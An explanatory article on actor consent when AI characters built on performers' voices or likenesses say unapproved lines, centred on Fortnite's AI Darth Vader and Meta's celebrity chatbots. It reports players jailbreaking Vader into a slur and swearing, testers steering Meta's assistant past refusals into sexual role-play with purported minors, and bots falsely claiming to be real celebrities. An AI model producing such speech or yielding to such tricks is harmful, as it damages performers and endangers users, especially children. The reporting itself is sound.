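# Performer consent when an AI character built on an actor's voice or likeness says things the actor never approved

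## How can a character built on a performer say things the performer never approved?

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real performer's voice or appearance that can produce performances the performer never gave. Over the past few years, game studios and AI companies have begun to combine these replicas with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, so that characters can hold unscripted conversations. The language model generates the words, while the performer provides the likeness, meaning the voice, face or body by which audiences recognise them. An actor can therefore agree to a character and later hear it say, in the actor's own voice, something the actor would have refused to read aloud. The best-known example is the Darth Vader that players of the online game Fortnite could talk to in 2025, which had the voice of James Earl Jones.

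### From the player's microphone to the performer's voice

Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, a guide for people who build their own worlds ("islands") inside Fortnite, includes a competitive barista among its sample characters. Suppose an actor recorded the barista's voice, and a player says through a headset that the café across the road makes better coffee. A few seconds later the barista answers, in the actor's voice, that thieves run that café and it ought to burn down. This exchange is invented, but games already use every step that would produce it.

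Many systems use a separate speech recogniser to turn the player's speech into text for a language model. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) describes a virtual-reality interrogation game that records the player's question as an audio clip. One system turns the clip into text, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, and another system turns the reply into speech. Epic's own models combine the first two steps, taking in the player's audio and returning a text reply, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*.

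The remark about coffee is only a small part of the text the model uses to write its reply. The operator, the company that runs the AI character and sets its filters, also supplies instructions, which come before the remark. In Fortnite, these are plain-language prompts that define how a character thinks, what it knows and how it behaves, according to Epic's introduction to the system, *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026). (An NPC, or non-player character, is a game character that no player controls.) The prototype in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) adds each character's relationships, history and manner of speaking. The model also receives the conversation so far, which the interrogation game keeps as a running text log so that the characters appear to remember it. A joke the player made about matches five minutes earlier could have influenced the barista's remark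 about fire.

This makes the reply hard to predict, even for the people who wrote the instructions. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) maps 42 academic studies of such characters and notes that small changes in context can alter the output even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. An operator therefore cannot find out what the barista will say by testing the scene once.

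The operator can use an output filter, software that checks each generated reply and can block or replace it before anyone hears it. Epic has added safety layers and filters to its models to keep replies within its Fortnite Developer Rules. Those rules forbid island builders from creating a character that gives medical guidance, plays a romantic partner, or tries to get around the safety systems. These are the operator's concerns, and a performer's may be quite different, so a remark about a burning café might well pass the filter.

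In the last step, a voice model speaks the text. A voice model is a speech generator trained or adjusted on recordings of one person, and Epic uses one from ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company. Only this step depends on the actor's work, which she did before the game came out. The model will speak whatever text it receives. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish vocal similarity from expressive delivery and from whether a spoken statement agrees with the state of the game. A voice model can do very well on similarity and delivery with a sentence that the performer would have refused to say.

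The actor sees none of the other steps as they happen, and she is unlikely to see them afterwards. A Fortnite player who dislikes a reply can report it from a menu, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. Epic stores no other player transcripts, so for most conversations the performer probably has nothing to review. The operator can also change the model that writes the replies, which can alter a character's temper while the voice stays the same. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the replies when Epic opened the feature for testing in April 2026, but Epic has since moved to models it hosts itself.

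### The recording booth and the running game

An actor in a recording booth has the script before she performs it. She can ask the director what a line is for, suggest another wording, or refuse to read it. Her control is far from complete, though. Studios keep their plots secret. In the 2025 bargaining over US video game work, the companies' final offer, which the performers' union SAG-AFTRA published as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), listed a code name for the game among the facts a studio should disclose when it seeks consent to certain replicas. The same offer left studios free to cut, re-time, stitch and re-pitch recordings without asking. Games have also long assembled speech by algorithm. A sports game may build its commentary by joining recorded fragments in an order that nobody planned, although an actor read and chose to say each fragment. A bargaining comparison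 from SAG-AFTRA (2025) distinguished this "procedural generation" from speech that generative AI creates during play.

A replica takes away that starting point. How much this matters depends on when the speech is generated. A studio makes pre-generated dialogue with a replica during production. A writer types the line, the voice model speaks it, and people can check it before release. The studio could also send it to the performer, though whether it must do so depends on the contract. In real-time generation, a replica produces speech while the audience is using the product, so nobody has heard it beforehand. The video game agreement that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2025 makes the same distinction. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm summary, reports that real-time generation under the agreement covers voiced dialogue that a replica produces dynamically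 in the released game and that the studio did not generate in advance.

Studios want replicas for both purposes. Bence Pajor, audio director of the shooter Arc Raiders, answered criticism of its use of generative AI by saying that recording all the voices was "not feasible" given the pace of development, as GamingBolt reported in *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges "Really Fair Criticism"* (2026). His argument is about cost and speed, and it also applies to lines that people could check. Real-time generation adds a problem of scale. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each exchange 50 lines with its characters, producing 50 million replies a day. At five seconds a reply, that is nearly eight years of speech for every day of play, more than any performer or the operator's staff could listen to.

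One compromise is to generate the dialogue in advance. In a system that Mian and colleagues describe, a language model writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones before the game launches, and a simple algorithm picks among them during play according to how the conversation is going. The game can still respond to the player to some extent, but the set of possible sentences is finite, so a performer could in principle read them all. Only three of the 42 studies generated material in advance in this way.

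### What a performer can agree to

The word "consent" covers three different things here, and a performer can give any one of them without the others.

A performer may agree to the making of a replica, which is the main subject of the AI contract rider from the US-based National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2026). The rider bars clients from using recordings for text-to-speech or AI training without the performer's knowledge and consent. An actor who signs away that protection has so far agreed only that a voice model of her may exist.

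A performer may also agree to a described kind of use. Under the 2025 video game agreement, consent counts only if the employer has given a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the description must cover whether the replica will speak in real time and whether the role involves sensitive content such as profanity or racial slurs. It might also cover the type of character, context, dialogue or gameplay, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). These details define a range of speech rather than the exact sentences the character will say.

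A performer may agree to particular words. Actors do this line by line in a recording booth, and it is sometimes possible with a replica too. *The Witcher 3 expansion uses AI to adjust Geralt's Polish voiceover* (VGC, 2026) reports that after Jacek Rozenek, the Polish voice of Geralt, had a stroke, the makers of the game's new expansion used AI, with his consent, to make his own lines sound as he used to.

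When a character's lines are generated in real time, the actor can agree to the replica and to the kind of use, but she can approve almost none of the lines themselves. The sentence about the burning café does not exist on the day she signs, so nobody can show it to her. She can forbid some things in advance, such as a slur or the name of a politician, but she never sees everything the character could still say. This is also why disputes over licensed replicas (those that a company makes or uses with permission) can be so unproductive. The company can truthfully say that the performer consented, meaning to the replica and the kind of use, while the performer can truthfully say that nobody asked her about the particular line.

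### The parties, and the routes to unapproved speech

Besides the performer and the operator, the parties include the user, who talks to the character, and the character owner, the company that holds the rights to it. The owner hardly matters for an invented barista, but a famous character usually belongs to a large studio, which can license it to an operator and whose interests may differ from the performer's. Several companies may also share one party's job. In Fortnite, an island builder writes the character's prompts and picks its voice, Epic runs the language model and the filters, and ElevenLabs supplies the voice technology. A performer who objects to a line may not know which of them caused it.

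The most familiar case is a licensee using the replica beyond the agreed purpose. For example, the studio that licensed the barista's voice for a game might use it in radio adverts for a betting site. The same thing can happen when a studio fails and someone buys its files. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* assures members that, for replicas made under one of the union's agreements for independent games, the buyer would need the performer's consent again before any future use.

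A second possibility is that the language model produces the words without anyone trying to elicit them. For example, a player might order a cappuccino and hear the barista tell a story about poisoning a rival. Mian and colleagues cite one study in which short personality prompts didn't cover every situation and the model filled the gaps with violence that nobody had intended. Researchers usually rely on the prompt to prevent this. Of the 42 studies, 37 used instructions about persona and role, and only two included a check that runs while the character is talking. These figures probably overstate how exposed a large operator is, because most of the studies were research prototypes and Epic, for one, runs filters on a commercial product. But they show that the academic work offers performers little protection.

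Users can also provoke the words deliberately. For example, a player might tell the barista that they are rehearsing a play together and that the barista's next line is a racial insult. Mian and colleagues report that players of Vaudeville, a mystery game with characters run by a language model, found ways to get the characters to break their instructions and shared them with each other. When players share tricks like this, only one of them has to discover a trick for the others to use it.

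Finally, someone may make a replica without permission. For example, a stranger could collect clips of the barista from a video site, train a voice model on them and post a recording in which the actor seems to endorse a candidate for mayor. An actor who has voiced Geralt wishes he could "sue every single AI platform" for stealing his voice, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Witcher 3's Geralt actor* (2026).

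Contracts, laws and technical controls each cover only some of these routes. The main legal tool in the United States is the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness.

| Route | Contract | Law | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee goes beyond the agreed purpose | Strong, since the licensee signed it | Useful where the performer never consented to the new use | Weak, since the licensee often holds the controls |
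| Language model produces the words unprompted | Only in advance, through duties on the operator | Uncertain, since the performer agreed to the replica | The most direct remedy, though filters miss things |
| User provokes the words | Binds the operator; the user has no contract with the performer | Uncertain, for the same reason | Partial, since players look for ways round it |
| Someone makes an unlicensed copy | None, since the copier signed nothing | The main remedy, if the performer can find the copier | A licensed operator's filters have no effect; tracing tools may help |

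The routes are less distinct than they look in a table, and much depends on how the contract described the use. Slator reports that under the 2025 agreement consent lapses automatically if the use of the replica no longer matches the description. Suppose the barista swears at a player. If the actor's contract described a gentle game for families and the operator's instructions called for a foul-mouthed barista, the operator has gone beyond the agreed purpose and the actor has a contract claim. If the description mentioned profanity, she agreed to that kind of speech, even if she objects to the particular sentence. If the contract described a gentle game and the instructions were gentle too, but the model swore anyway, it is much less clear whether the operator has broken its promise or has only failed to prevent an accident.

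## What happened when Fortnite's Darth Vader spoke in James Earl Jones's voice?

In May 2025, Fortnite introduced an AI Darth Vader that spoke in James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had agreed to a digital replica of his Vader voice, and after his death his family endorsed its use in the game. On the morning the character went live, players were already sharing recordings of it swearing and using a slur. The permissions the companies had announced were real, but none of the people who gave them had heard those lines.

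### What Jones agreed to

Jones first voiced Vader in 1977. By 2022 he was 91 and had told Lucasfilm, the Disney-owned studio behind Star Wars, that he was looking into winding the character down. For the television series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, the studio used Respeecher, a Ukrainian company that recreates voices with AI. In September 2022, TheWrap reported, citing Vanity Fair, that Respeecher had trained its software on dozens of recordings to recover the menace of the 1977 performance, with Jones as a guide. His family told both companies that he was pleased with the results and that they could keep recreating his voice in future projects.

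Reports differ on what Jones signed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *James Earl Jones has stepped back from voicing Darth Vader* (2022), he let Disney and Lucasfilm use AI and archival recordings in future Star Wars projects. The subheading of Gizmodo's *Epic Used AI to Bring James Earl Jones' Vader Voice to 'Fortnite'* says he sold the rights to Respeecher, but the article itself says he signed them over to Lucasfilm. Most accounts name Lucasfilm, which is more likely because it owns the character and had hired Respeecher. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned games or limited what Vader might say.

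When Jones agreed, the project at hand was a television series with pre-generated dialogue. Writers had fixed the words, sound editors could listen to every line, and Jones could hear the result. The press reported his agreement about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when "future Star Wars projects" would have suggested more films and series, and perhaps scripted games. The phrase is broad enough to include a Vader who improvises, but no public account describes anyone asking Jones about one.

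Jones died on 9 September 2024, at 93, while video game performers were on strike over AI. Members of the union's negotiating committee cited his arrangement as a model. One member, Zeke Alton, told Parvini (2024), in *James Earl Jones’ voice has been immortalized by AI*, that "we wouldn't be on strike" if companies gave every actor the consent, compensation and transparency they had given Jones. Sarah Elmaleh, who chaired the committee, also thought the contract could set an example, but she worried about people confusing the surface of a voice with a performance. Another actor, Brock Powell, objected that a permanent replica of Jones could put "voice matchers" out of work. Studios had long hired these performers to imitate a famous voice when its owner was unavailable. The same complaint appeared in a legal charge eight months later.

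### The family's approval, and who made the voice

Epic announced the talking Vader on 16 May 2025. In *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), the company thanked Jones's estate "for the opportunity" and printed a statement from his family. The family wrote that Jones had felt Vader's voice was "inseparable from the story of Star Wars" and had wanted fans of all ages to go on experiencing it. They hoped the Fortnite collaboration would let older and newer fans enjoy the character. Disney described "close consultation" with the family and said it and Epic had built the feature with a focus on transparency, consent and safety.

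This filled part of the gap that Jones's own agreement had left. He had consented to a replica and to a broad class of projects, and his relatives now publicly supported one particular project, a character that would talk back to players. They presumably knew that Vader would improvise, since that was the whole attraction. But their statement is about keeping a beloved character alive, and it contains nothing about the range of things he might say. (Whether relatives can consent for a dead performer at all is a moral question for a later section.)

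Epic's launch post lists two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5. Its FAQ, which eWeek quotes, says that Gemini generated the dialogue and that "the audio itself" came from ElevenLabs. Some coverage mistakenly gave Respeecher a part too, because it had made the television replica. Gizmodo named ElevenLabs' model in one paragraph but suggested in another that the arrangement with Respeecher was now at work in the game.

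It is less clear which recordings ElevenLabs' model was trained on. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) points to Jones's performances in Star Wars, while Epic's launch post doesn't mention the training recordings. Either way, the replica Jones had guided and been pleased with was Respeecher's. If he gave his permission to Lucasfilm, the studio could probably choose another supplier, but his approval of how the earlier replica sounded doesn't cover the new one.

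### The first morning

Vader appeared in the game as an enemy whom players could defeat and recruit. Once he joined, anyone in the squad could press a button and speak to him. The model had information about the game as well as the player's question. According to VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite*, Vader could discuss the squad's weapons and eliminations, nearby loot, the distance to the storm that closes in on players, and the outfits they were wearing.

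PC Gamer reported that within a couple of hours a clip was circulating in which Vader used a strong expletive while scolding a well-known streamer for her vulgarity. Another player then got him to say an anti-gay slur, and others seem to have tricked him into crude puns. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* collected some milder remarks from the same day. Asked about Spanish, Vader called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders" and said it had minimal strategic value. Near an officially licensed Jeep, he told a player that he saw little purpose in it.

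Deliberate provocation by players, one of the four routes to unapproved speech described earlier, produced the worst lines. The remarks about Spanish and the Jeep fit that route less well, because the model improvised them in character when a player asked an ordinary question or was standing next to a car. Jones might have laughed at both lines. But performers usually negotiate separately before their voices promote or disparage a product, and here the character assessed the Jeep in a voice that most listeners knew as his, without any such negotiation.

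Epic had put safeguards on the character before releasing it. Gemini has safety settings that customers can adjust, as Game File noted, and Epic told the site that its team had added its own system instructions and filters. People examining the game's files found a list of the instructions, and VideoGamer published many of the reported prompts. Vader was never to use romantic or sexual language or "say or repeat any offensive word", and he had to stay away from politics, religion, hate speech, terrorism and eating disorders. He was to direct players who expressed sadness or anxiety to professional help, quote no more than two lines from any work outside Disney and Star Wars, and identify himself only as Darth Vader, never as human.

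The expletive broke that last instruction, but the reply otherwise followed the brief. Vader stayed in character and sternly disapproved of swearing, using the swear word as he did so. This shows how weak an instruction to a language model can be. The model takes the instruction into account as more text when it composes a reply, but nothing forces it to comply. An output filter should be stricter, but Epic's let through one of the best-known swear words in English. Epic's launch-day statements to reporters did not explain how.

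The official Fortnite account explained the slur by saying that Vader was responding to the context set up by the player's prompt, in which the word had a different meaning. That may well be why the model produced it, and a check that judges meaning could conceivably have passed the reply for the same reason. But the clip is what spreads, and someone who hears only the clip hears James Earl Jones's voice using a slur.

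Epic also had Vader leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break his instructions, and that player could not recruit him again in the same session. This works against a player who needs many attempts but does little against one who copies a trick that has already worked for someone else, and social media was full of such tricks that morning.

### What the fix covered

In a statement that Gizmodo carried, an Epic representative told the games site Kotaku that the company had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing and that "this shouldn't happen again". Epic made its public announcement later that morning, a few hours after the first clip had begun to spread. Epic said it had also changed the game so that Vader would not repeat the response containing the slur.

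Both fixes dealt with replies that players had already recorded. Epic did not say whether it had blocked particular words, rewritten Vader's instructions or changed the filters more generally, and these would have had different effects. Blocking particular words, for example, would not stop an insult made from ordinary ones, and it would have done nothing about the Jeep. Epic also did not announce any change for the milder remarks, which broke none of the instructions that VideoGamer published, unless the one about Spanish counts as hate speech.

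The software fix also did not remove the clips players had already posted, which kept circulating with Jones's voice on them. His family had no easy way to find out what else the character had said. Disney had promised parents that Epic would not store players' audio or transcripts of the conversations. That was a sensible promise to make about children, but it left the estate dependent on what players chose to post or report.

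Published reactions to the clips came mostly from journalists and players. PC Gamer's reporter doubted that Jones had hoped fans would coax slurs out of his voice, and called the result disrespectful "regardless of what rights were signed away". None of the launch-day reports quotes a complaint from the family, but that doesn't prove the relatives were content, since a family doing business with Disney might well prefer to complain in private.

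Epic's list of forbidden topics mostly reflects concern for players, especially young ones, though a few entries protect Disney's property or keep Vader in role. Epic and Disney had their own reasons to stop slurs and swearing, which also served Jones's interests. Where a performer's interests differ from the companies', only the contract protects him. An actor who strongly opposed gambling, or who never discussed his health in public, would have needed someone to add those limits to the instructions. None of the published instructions mentions Jones, though the list may be incomplete, and his estate may have made requests that were never made public.

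### The union's charge

On 19 May, three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces collective bargaining law. The charge named Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that employs Fortnite's voice performers under the union's contract. Although it came soon after the clips, the charge was not about what Vader had said.

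In a single sentence, SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that Llama changed terms of employment without notice or an opportunity to bargain by "utilizing AI-generated voices to replace bargaining unit work". The bargaining unit is the group of workers for whom a union negotiates. The provision SAG-AFTRA relied on makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to bargain with that union, and an employer can violate it by changing working conditions unilaterally, even if the change is harmless. The charge doesn't mention the slur, and the union could have filed it even if Vader had said nothing objectionable.

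In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA said it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, and welcomed technology that brings famous roles to new generations. It did not criticise the family's decision, but objected on behalf of other actors, including the voice matchers who had played Vader in earlier games. On this view, Jones's estate could license his voice but could not waive the bargaining rights of the people it replaced. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica* summarised the position in those terms, and the law firm Proskauer also described the dispute as being about process rather than technology.

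Fortnite came out years before the strike, and Epic told Game File that it was not a struck game, so the union could not treat the new Vader as a breach of the strike. On launch day Game File had also reasoned that, with Jones dead, the use of his voice no longer involved the union. In its charge, the union tried to get around this by relying on the living actors who would otherwise have had the job. It is uncertain whether the charge would have succeeded. Proskauer noted that such disputes can depend on the wording of the employer's contract, particularly how much freedom it gives management to introduce new technology.

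SAG-AFTRA's charge is indirectly connected to what Vader said. When a studio hires a voice matcher, that person reads each line before an audience hears it in something like Jones's voice, and can object to a slur or refuse to say it. The matcher has no authority to speak for Jones, but replacing the matcher removed the last performer who could refuse a particular line. SAG-AFTRA did not make this argument, and a Board ruling in its favour would not itself have given anyone the right to approve Vader's lines. The usual remedy in such cases is an order to bargain, sometimes with compensation for lost work.

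The Board probably never ruled. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union had withdrawn the charge, citing posts on X from 31 July 2025, including one by a well-known Fortnite leaker. The site advised caution because neither the union nor Epic had confirmed this. The timing is at least plausible, since SAG-AFTRA's members had ratified the new video game agreement earlier that month, with terms on real-time generation that a later section examines. If the report is right, the case set no precedent on whether an employer must bargain before a dead star's replica takes over work that living actors used to do.

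### From one character to many

Digital Watch's *Epic adds AI NPC tools to Fortnite* reports that, soon after Vader's debut, Epic said it would also let people who build Fortnite islands create their own talking characters using its safety systems. Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life* describes a smaller experiment in the game's LEGO mode. Two characters with generated dialogue reacted when players gave them items or made gestures, but players could not speak to them. This design kept real-time generation and removed the easiest way for players to provoke unwanted dialogue, but it also removed the conversation that had made Vader popular.

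The full tool, which Epic calls "conversations", opened for testing in April 2026. Epic had written Vader's instructions itself, but island builders write the instructions for their own characters. Besides the bans on medical advice, romantic companions and evading the safety systems, Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) requires a character to suit its island's content rating and follow the general rules on language. Those rules prohibit hateful language and sexual expletives, which covers both of the notorious Vader clips. Builders who break the rules risk penalties up to an account ban.

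The rules still allow things that an actor might refuse. They permit infrequent mild profanity and innuendo, romantic themes within limits, and commercial content, including whole islands that promote a brand. A character could therefore make a suggestive joke, or praise a product its voice actor dislikes, without breaking any rule. The section on conversations doesn't mention the actors. Any say they have over such uses comes from their own contracts, which are not public.

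On 16 July 2026 Epic gave 36 of its own Fortnite characters, including Fishstick, ready-made voices and personalities for use on islands made by outside developers. Epic wrote in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) that the voices come from "independent professional actors". The actors had recorded performances specifically for these islands and had agreed that Epic could use them to develop voice models for the characters' spoken responses. This is clearer than anything public about Jones's agreement. The actors consented to a replica and to a described kind of use, knowing where the characters would appear and that a language model would supply the words. Like Jones's family, they had not approved the particular words the characters would say.

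The site tbreak interpreted Epic's emphasis on the actors' agreement as a response to the trouble over Vader, and noted that Epic had not said whether the actors belonged to SAG-AFTRA or any other union. "Independent" might mean non-union or only freelance, and many union members are freelance. The 2025 video game agreement, which requires a reasonably specific description, protects people working under it, but a non-union actor would get the same protection only if her own contract included it. Epic has not announced any right for the actors to limit content, such as by excluding certain subjects.

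This first step did not include the actors who had voiced characters in Fortnite's main game. Epic said it would next work with "the relevant guilds" and those performers to explore making their original voices available. That is a friendlier approach than the one SAG-AFTRA had complained about, but Epic still used replicas of other people's voices for its characters before reaching terms with the original actors.

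Epic did add one control that could help a performer. From 30 July, when builders could first publish islands with talking characters, it locked the voices and personalities of some of the 36 so that builders could not, for example, make Fishstick foul-mouthed. 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, puts the number at 17. Epic presented the personas as a way to make characters sound as players expect, and any benefit to the actor is a by-product. The lock also doesn't stop players from getting a character to say something it shouldn't by talking to it, as they did with Vader.

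The technology that generates the actors' voices has also changed since they signed. In July, 3DM reported that conversations used ElevenLabs' Eleven V3 model, and by late November Epic Games' documentation listed V4 Turbo. An actor who lets a company use her performances "to develop voice models" has probably agreed to such upgrades, but a newer model may deliver an angry or flirtatious line more convincingly than the one she had in mind.

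No episode like Vader's appears to have drawn press attention since the islands opened, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Strangers shared the Vader clips because they recognized the voice immediately, and the attention led to a fix before lunchtime. Few players could name the actor behind Fishstick. If the character said something the actor found intolerable on a small island, perhaps nobody would film it, and Epic would have a transcript only if the player had reported the conversation.

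## What have other replicas said that performers objected to?

Players spread Vader's swearing because they enjoyed showing it off, but most of the other well-documented cases came to light because someone looked for them. The closest parallel to Vader is Meta's AI assistant, which used licensed celebrity voices for the kind of speech Meta had reportedly promised the performers it would prevent. In the remaining cases, the performers had not licensed their voices or likenesses.

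### Meta's licensed voices

Meta began with celebrities' faces in 2023, when it announced characters that looked like famous people but had other names and personalities. A language model wrote their replies as text. Sternlicht (2023), in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady*, tested several before their public release. Coco, who looked like the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio, said she had no favourite order at Dunkin' because coffee made her jittery, although D'Amelio had a multi-year partnership with the chain. Tom Brady's character, Bru, said the quarterback Colin Kaepernick was out of work because he "ain't good enough". The Daily Beast's *AI Tom Brady Trash-Talks Colin Kaepernick* pointed out that Brady had publicly called Kaepernick a "damn good quarterback".

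A filter for bad language would allow both replies, although a performer could lose a contract or a friendship over either one. Meta's representative told Sternlicht that people should think of the celebrities as actors playing AIs. But, as Sternlicht observed, a film actor can refuse a line that criticizes a sponsor. Meta dropped the characters in 2024, according to Futurism.

By then Meta was negotiating for celebrity voices, and Shaw (2024), in *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race*, reported that talks with some performers' representatives had stopped and started many times. Meta wanted to use the voices in many ways for a fixed term, but the representatives wanted stricter limits. Meta had already agreed terms with SAG-AFTRA. That September Meta (2024) announced that its assistant, Meta AI, would soon be able to speak in the voices of Awkwafina, Judi Dench, John Cena, Keegan-Michael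 Key and Kristen Bell.

The performers had therefore agreed to a replica for broad use as a general-purpose assistant that talks with anyone, apparently with one exclusion. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta paid up to seven figures for a voice and assured the celebrities that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit discussions. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and the contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether the assurance is a written term.

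The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months, after learning that Meta's own staff were worried about them. The assistant was as willing to engage in sexual role-play in the celebrity voices as in its ordinary one, and it did so in Cena's voice with a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. In another conversation, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on Cena with a 17-year-old fan. The chatbot described the officer arresting "John Cena" for statutory rape, and Cena losing his wrestling contract, titles and sponsors. Two years earlier, Meta could argue that Coco was a fictional character, but here the chatbot was speaking as Cena himself about crimes he had not committed.

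Bell's voice raised a different problem because the assistant also played Princess Anna, her character in Disney's *Frozen*. Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors* quotes a romantic reply in her voice to a user the assistant addressed as a 12-year-old boy. Bell could license her voice to Meta but not the character of Anna, which Disney owns. The model had presumably learned from its training text that Bell played Anna, and it combined the voice and the character when a tester asked.

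The testers steered the conversations towards sexual subjects, and Meta called their methods manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use the product. The assistant often refused at first or tried to change the subject to something innocent, like building a snowman, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the team was being too cautious. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

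The testers' persistence helps Meta's defence if Meta promised to take reasonable care, but matters little if it promised outright that the voices would not be used this way. Either way, a performer who had obtained such an assurance in 2024 had no obvious way to learn that the general rules on explicit content now had an exception, or whether that exception applied to their voice.

The strongest objection came from Disney, which owns the characters. It said it had never authorised Meta to put them in inappropriate scenarios and had demanded an immediate end to the "harmful misuse of our intellectual property". Representatives for Cena and Dench did not respond to the Journal, and Bell's spokesman declined to comment. Their silence is hard to interpret because the performers had paid contracts with Meta. If the reported assurance is accurate, everyone involved understood in advance that the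 performers would not want this.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its assistant. It also sharply curbed, but did not eliminate, explicit audio in the licensed voices. On 27 May 2025, attorneys general from 28 states wrote to Meta about the report. In the letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published, they quoted the Cena conversations at length and asked six questions, all about guardrails, role-play and children. They wrote that the personas "impersonate celebrities" and did not mention that Meta had paid for the voices. The officials were reasonably more concerned with children than with actors, but as a result they did not ask Meta what it had promised the performers.

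In November 2026, Dench signed an open letter organised by the British actors' union Equity. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) describes the letter as a call to protect actors from AI companies that use their identities without permission. Meta had Dench's permission, so the complaint does not obviously apply to her own arrangement with the company.

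### Celebrity chatbots that nobody had licensed

Four months after the Journal's investigation, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) reported on dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. None of the stars had agreed to a replica, how it would be used or what it would say.

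Over several weeks of testing, Reuters found that the bots often insisted they were the real people and routinely made sexual advances. Some invited the tester to meet. A Taylor Swift bot proposed writing "a love story" about the tester and "a certain blonde singer". When testers asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult stars produced realistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. Reuters also found bots of child actors, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, admitted that the company's tools should not have made any pictures of the children.

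Users had built many of these bots with Meta's chatbot tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. Stone described the employee's bots as product testing. The counters on all of the employee's chatbots, including some not based on celebrities, showed a total of more than 10 million interactions. A platform's argument that it only supplied the tool is much weaker when a product leader in its own AI division makes the bots and the company offers them to the public.

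Stone also argued that Meta's rules forbade "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parodies. Reuters found several without the label, and labelled bots still kept insisting they were the real celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published, and Stone declined to comment on the removals. He said Meta was revising its guidelines, but only in connection with a separate passage about romantic conversations with children.

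Hathaway's spokesman said that she knew of the intimate images and was considering her response. Most of the other stars' representatives did not reply or declined to comment. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, warned of a risk to stars' safety. Stars already have stalkers, and a bot that claims to be a particular actor and invites people to visit might encourage one to turn up. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties died after a fall on his way to New York, where a Meta chatbot had asked him to visit. That bot was a variant of a character Meta had originally made with Kendall Jenner. Her representative did not respond, and it is not publicly known whether her agreement allowed Meta to go on making variants of the character.

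Unlicensed chatbots have copied performers' voices too. In September 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published tests of Character.AI, an app on which users create characters for others to talk to. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) reported that bots on the app mimicked the voices and likenesses of the actor Timothée Chalamet, the singer Chappell Roan and the American footballer Patrick Mahomes. In the transcripts from ParentsTogether Action (2025), the Chalamet and Roan bots behaved romantically towards testers posing as children. According to Futurism, Character.AI's head of trust and safety responded much as Meta had, saying that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", though he accepted that the company had to keep making the platform safer.

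### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2, which turned written descriptions into short videos with sound, had stricter written rules than Meta's chatbots. When the company released it to invited users in autumn 2025, its policy required people to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had not opted in, but users could still generate videos of him. *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously* mentions one of him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson.

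The selfie is far milder than anything in the Meta cases, and Cranston's complaint was about permission more than content. He told SAG-AFTRA what had happened and said he was concerned "not just for myself, but for all performers", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. On 20 October 2025 he, the union, OpenAI and three bodies representing talent agents issued a joint statement. In the text SAG-AFTRA (2025) released, OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

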